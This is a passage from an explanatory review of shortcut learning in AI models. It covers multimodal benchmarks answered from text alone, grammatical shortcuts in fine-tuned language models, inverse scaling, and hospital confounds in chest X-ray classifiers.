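| Change to the options | GPT-5 without image | GPT-5 with image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| New order | 32.0% | 70.9% |
| All four wrong options taken from other questions | 20.0% | 90.9% |

The first row shows that GPT-5 used the images but could also exploit cues in the text. Its score without images is what a model would get by answering 22% of the questions correctly and guessing on the rest. In the last row, accuracy without images fell to chance once the original wrong options were gone. This suggests that the original combination of options had helped, perhaps because the questions were in GPT-5's training data. The effect of reordering the options is less certain, since the drop without images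 amounts to ten questions.

Gu and colleagues replaced the images in 40 questions so that a formerly wrong option became correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. A model that ignored the image would have kept choosing the old answer, so GPT-5 still followed the new image about half the time. The researchers acknowledge that some of the drop may be due to harder images.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models on six benchmarks. Without images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average, and they often described images they had not been given. This percentage overstates their use of textual cues because it includes lucky guesses. On the 175 questions above, for example, GPT-5 kept 57% of its score without images, but guessing alone would have kept 30%.

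Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion weights on questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. On unseen questions from the same benchmark, it outscored all the multimodal models they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The benchmark's text therefore contains a strong shortcut, but the result does not show how much the multimodal models use it when they have the image.

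Telling a model to guess may not show the full effect of the shortcut. GPT-5.1 did worse when told the image was missing than when it answered as if it had one. Newer models have since replaced the four that Asadi and colleagues tested.

### Sentence structure in place of subject matter

Text-only models can also learn shortcuts from grammar. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied cases in which questions on one subject tend to share a sentence structure. In their example, a model that correctly answers "Where is Paris located?" with "France" also gives that answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless string with the same sequence of parts of speech.

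To measure the effect, they fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on facts from Wikipedia, using a different sentence structure for each type of fact. They then asked the models for the same facts using the sentence structure of another type.

| Model size | Usual structure | Another subject's structure | Paraphrase, same subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 93% | 42% | 53% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 51% | 75% |
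| 13 billion | 94% | 40% | 84% |

The models still gave many correct answers when the structure changed, so they had learned more than the structure. But replacing key words with their opposites while keeping the usual structure left accuracy at 90% or higher. The models therefore gave the expected answer even when it no longer fit the question.

Shaib and colleagues also devised a test for trained models. They used a tweet sentiment task and replaced key words in the prompts with synonyms. When the prompt's structure came from a different subject, accuracy fell from 85% to 48% for OLMo-2-7B and from 69% to 36% for GPT-4o. They call the GPT-4o result speculative because they could not confirm what data the model was trained on.

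The test is also biased because it classifies a structure as belonging to the subject if the model answered the original wording correctly, and as foreign otherwise. A prompt that fails in its original wording will probably fail with synonyms too, so some drop would appear even if structure and subject were not linked. The fine-tuning experiment avoids this problem, so it is stronger evidence. Shaib and colleagues did not test reasoning models.

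### What scale and broader data change

Larger OLMo-2 models handled paraphrases better, but not a structure from another subject. Gu and colleagues also report real but modest gains across generations of multimodal models. On the 175 image-dependent questions, accuracy with the image was 46.3% for GPT-4o and 66.3% for GPT-5. Without the image, GPT-4o scored 3.4%, mostly because it refused to answer, while GPT-5 scored 37.7%. GPT-5 was better at the intended task, but it also answered from textual cues more often and may have been better at doing so.

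Broader data also has mixed effects. In the pneumonia study, training on data from both hospitals created the hospital shortcut. Yet the network trained this way had an AUC of 0.815 in Indiana, compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for networks trained on data from one hospital. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but the extra images may have improved what the network learned about lungs while also adding a shortcut. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that shortcut learning is not specific to certain architectures and that more data does not necessarily reduce it.

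More capable models can also use shortcuts that weaker ones miss. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a test in which a model must judge whether a bet was wise. In every worked example in the prompt, wise bets won and unwise ones lost. Smaller models answered almost at random, while larger ones picked up the pattern and consistently gave wrong answers when a wise bet lost or an unwise one won.

More test-time computation can have a similar effect. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), models predicted students' grades from the students' habits. Hours of study were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. Without worked examples, some models gave more weight to sleep, activity and stress as they reasoned for longer, and their accuracy fell. A cue can thus be more available to a stronger model, which may easily extract cues that a weaker one misses.

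### When a spurious feature is useful

A cue that has nothing to do with the anatomy of a disease, such as the hospital where an X-ray was taken, can still improve a diagnosis. Suppose a shadow on an X-ray is ten times as likely in a patient with pneumonia as in one without. At the pneumonia rates in Zech and colleagues' data, a patient with that shadow has an 84% probability of pneumonia at Mount Sinai and an 11% probability at the NIH. If a model will serve only these two hospitals, and their rates stay the same, ignoring the hospital would make its predictions worse. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* notes that hospital and scanner can reflect how severe a disease is or which patients doctors refer, so forcing a model to ignore them may remove useful information along with the shortcut.

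In the Indiana test, an X-ray with the same shadow should give a probability of pneumonia of about 9%, but a network that misclassified it as a Mount Sinai image would give 84%. Part of the difference between the hospitals also came from labelling, because the Mount Sinai labels counted a case as positive when a radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. To that extent, the hospital mark predicted how someone had labelled the report, which doesn't help diagnose patients at any hospital.

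A correlation that holds everywhere can still be useless or harmful for the decision a model supports. Chest drains accompany collapsed lungs in most hospitals, but doctors insert them after the diagnosis. Zech and colleagues warn that a model relying on drains could miss the condition in emergency patients, who don't have a drain yet.

### What a fall in accuracy leaves open

A model relied on a cue if its accuracy falls when researchers remove or alter that cue but changes little after a comparable change elsewhere in the input. This test does not explain why the model relied on the cue. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) lists several possible reasons, including that the task never specified which features to use, that the shortcut was easier to learn, and that the core feature was noisier than the shortcut.

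The medical cases point most clearly to the data as the source of the shortcut. Zech and colleagues changed how well the network's performance carried over to Indiana by changing only the pneumonia rates. In the first COVID-19 dataset, the shortcut had no exceptions, so even a learner that explained away perfectly would have had no evidence for giving the shortcut less credit. The training procedure may still have determined how the network divided credit between the lungs and the markers, but the drop in accuracy can't separate that effect from the effect of the data.

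Identifying a failure to discount would require knowing how much weight the best predictor would give the cue. Hermann and colleagues could calculate this because they generated their own data, but nobody knows the right weight for a scanner mark in a hospital archive. Identifying the failure would also require tracking the cue's credit during training to see whether it fell when the core feature alone predicted the label. Improvement after last-layer retraining or whitening would not be enough to show a failure to discount, since both methods can reduce reliance on a shortcut regardless of what caused that reliance.

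Published cases are also weak evidence of how common shortcuts are, because researchers tend to examine models they already suspect and can only test for cues they have thought of or that their tools can detect.
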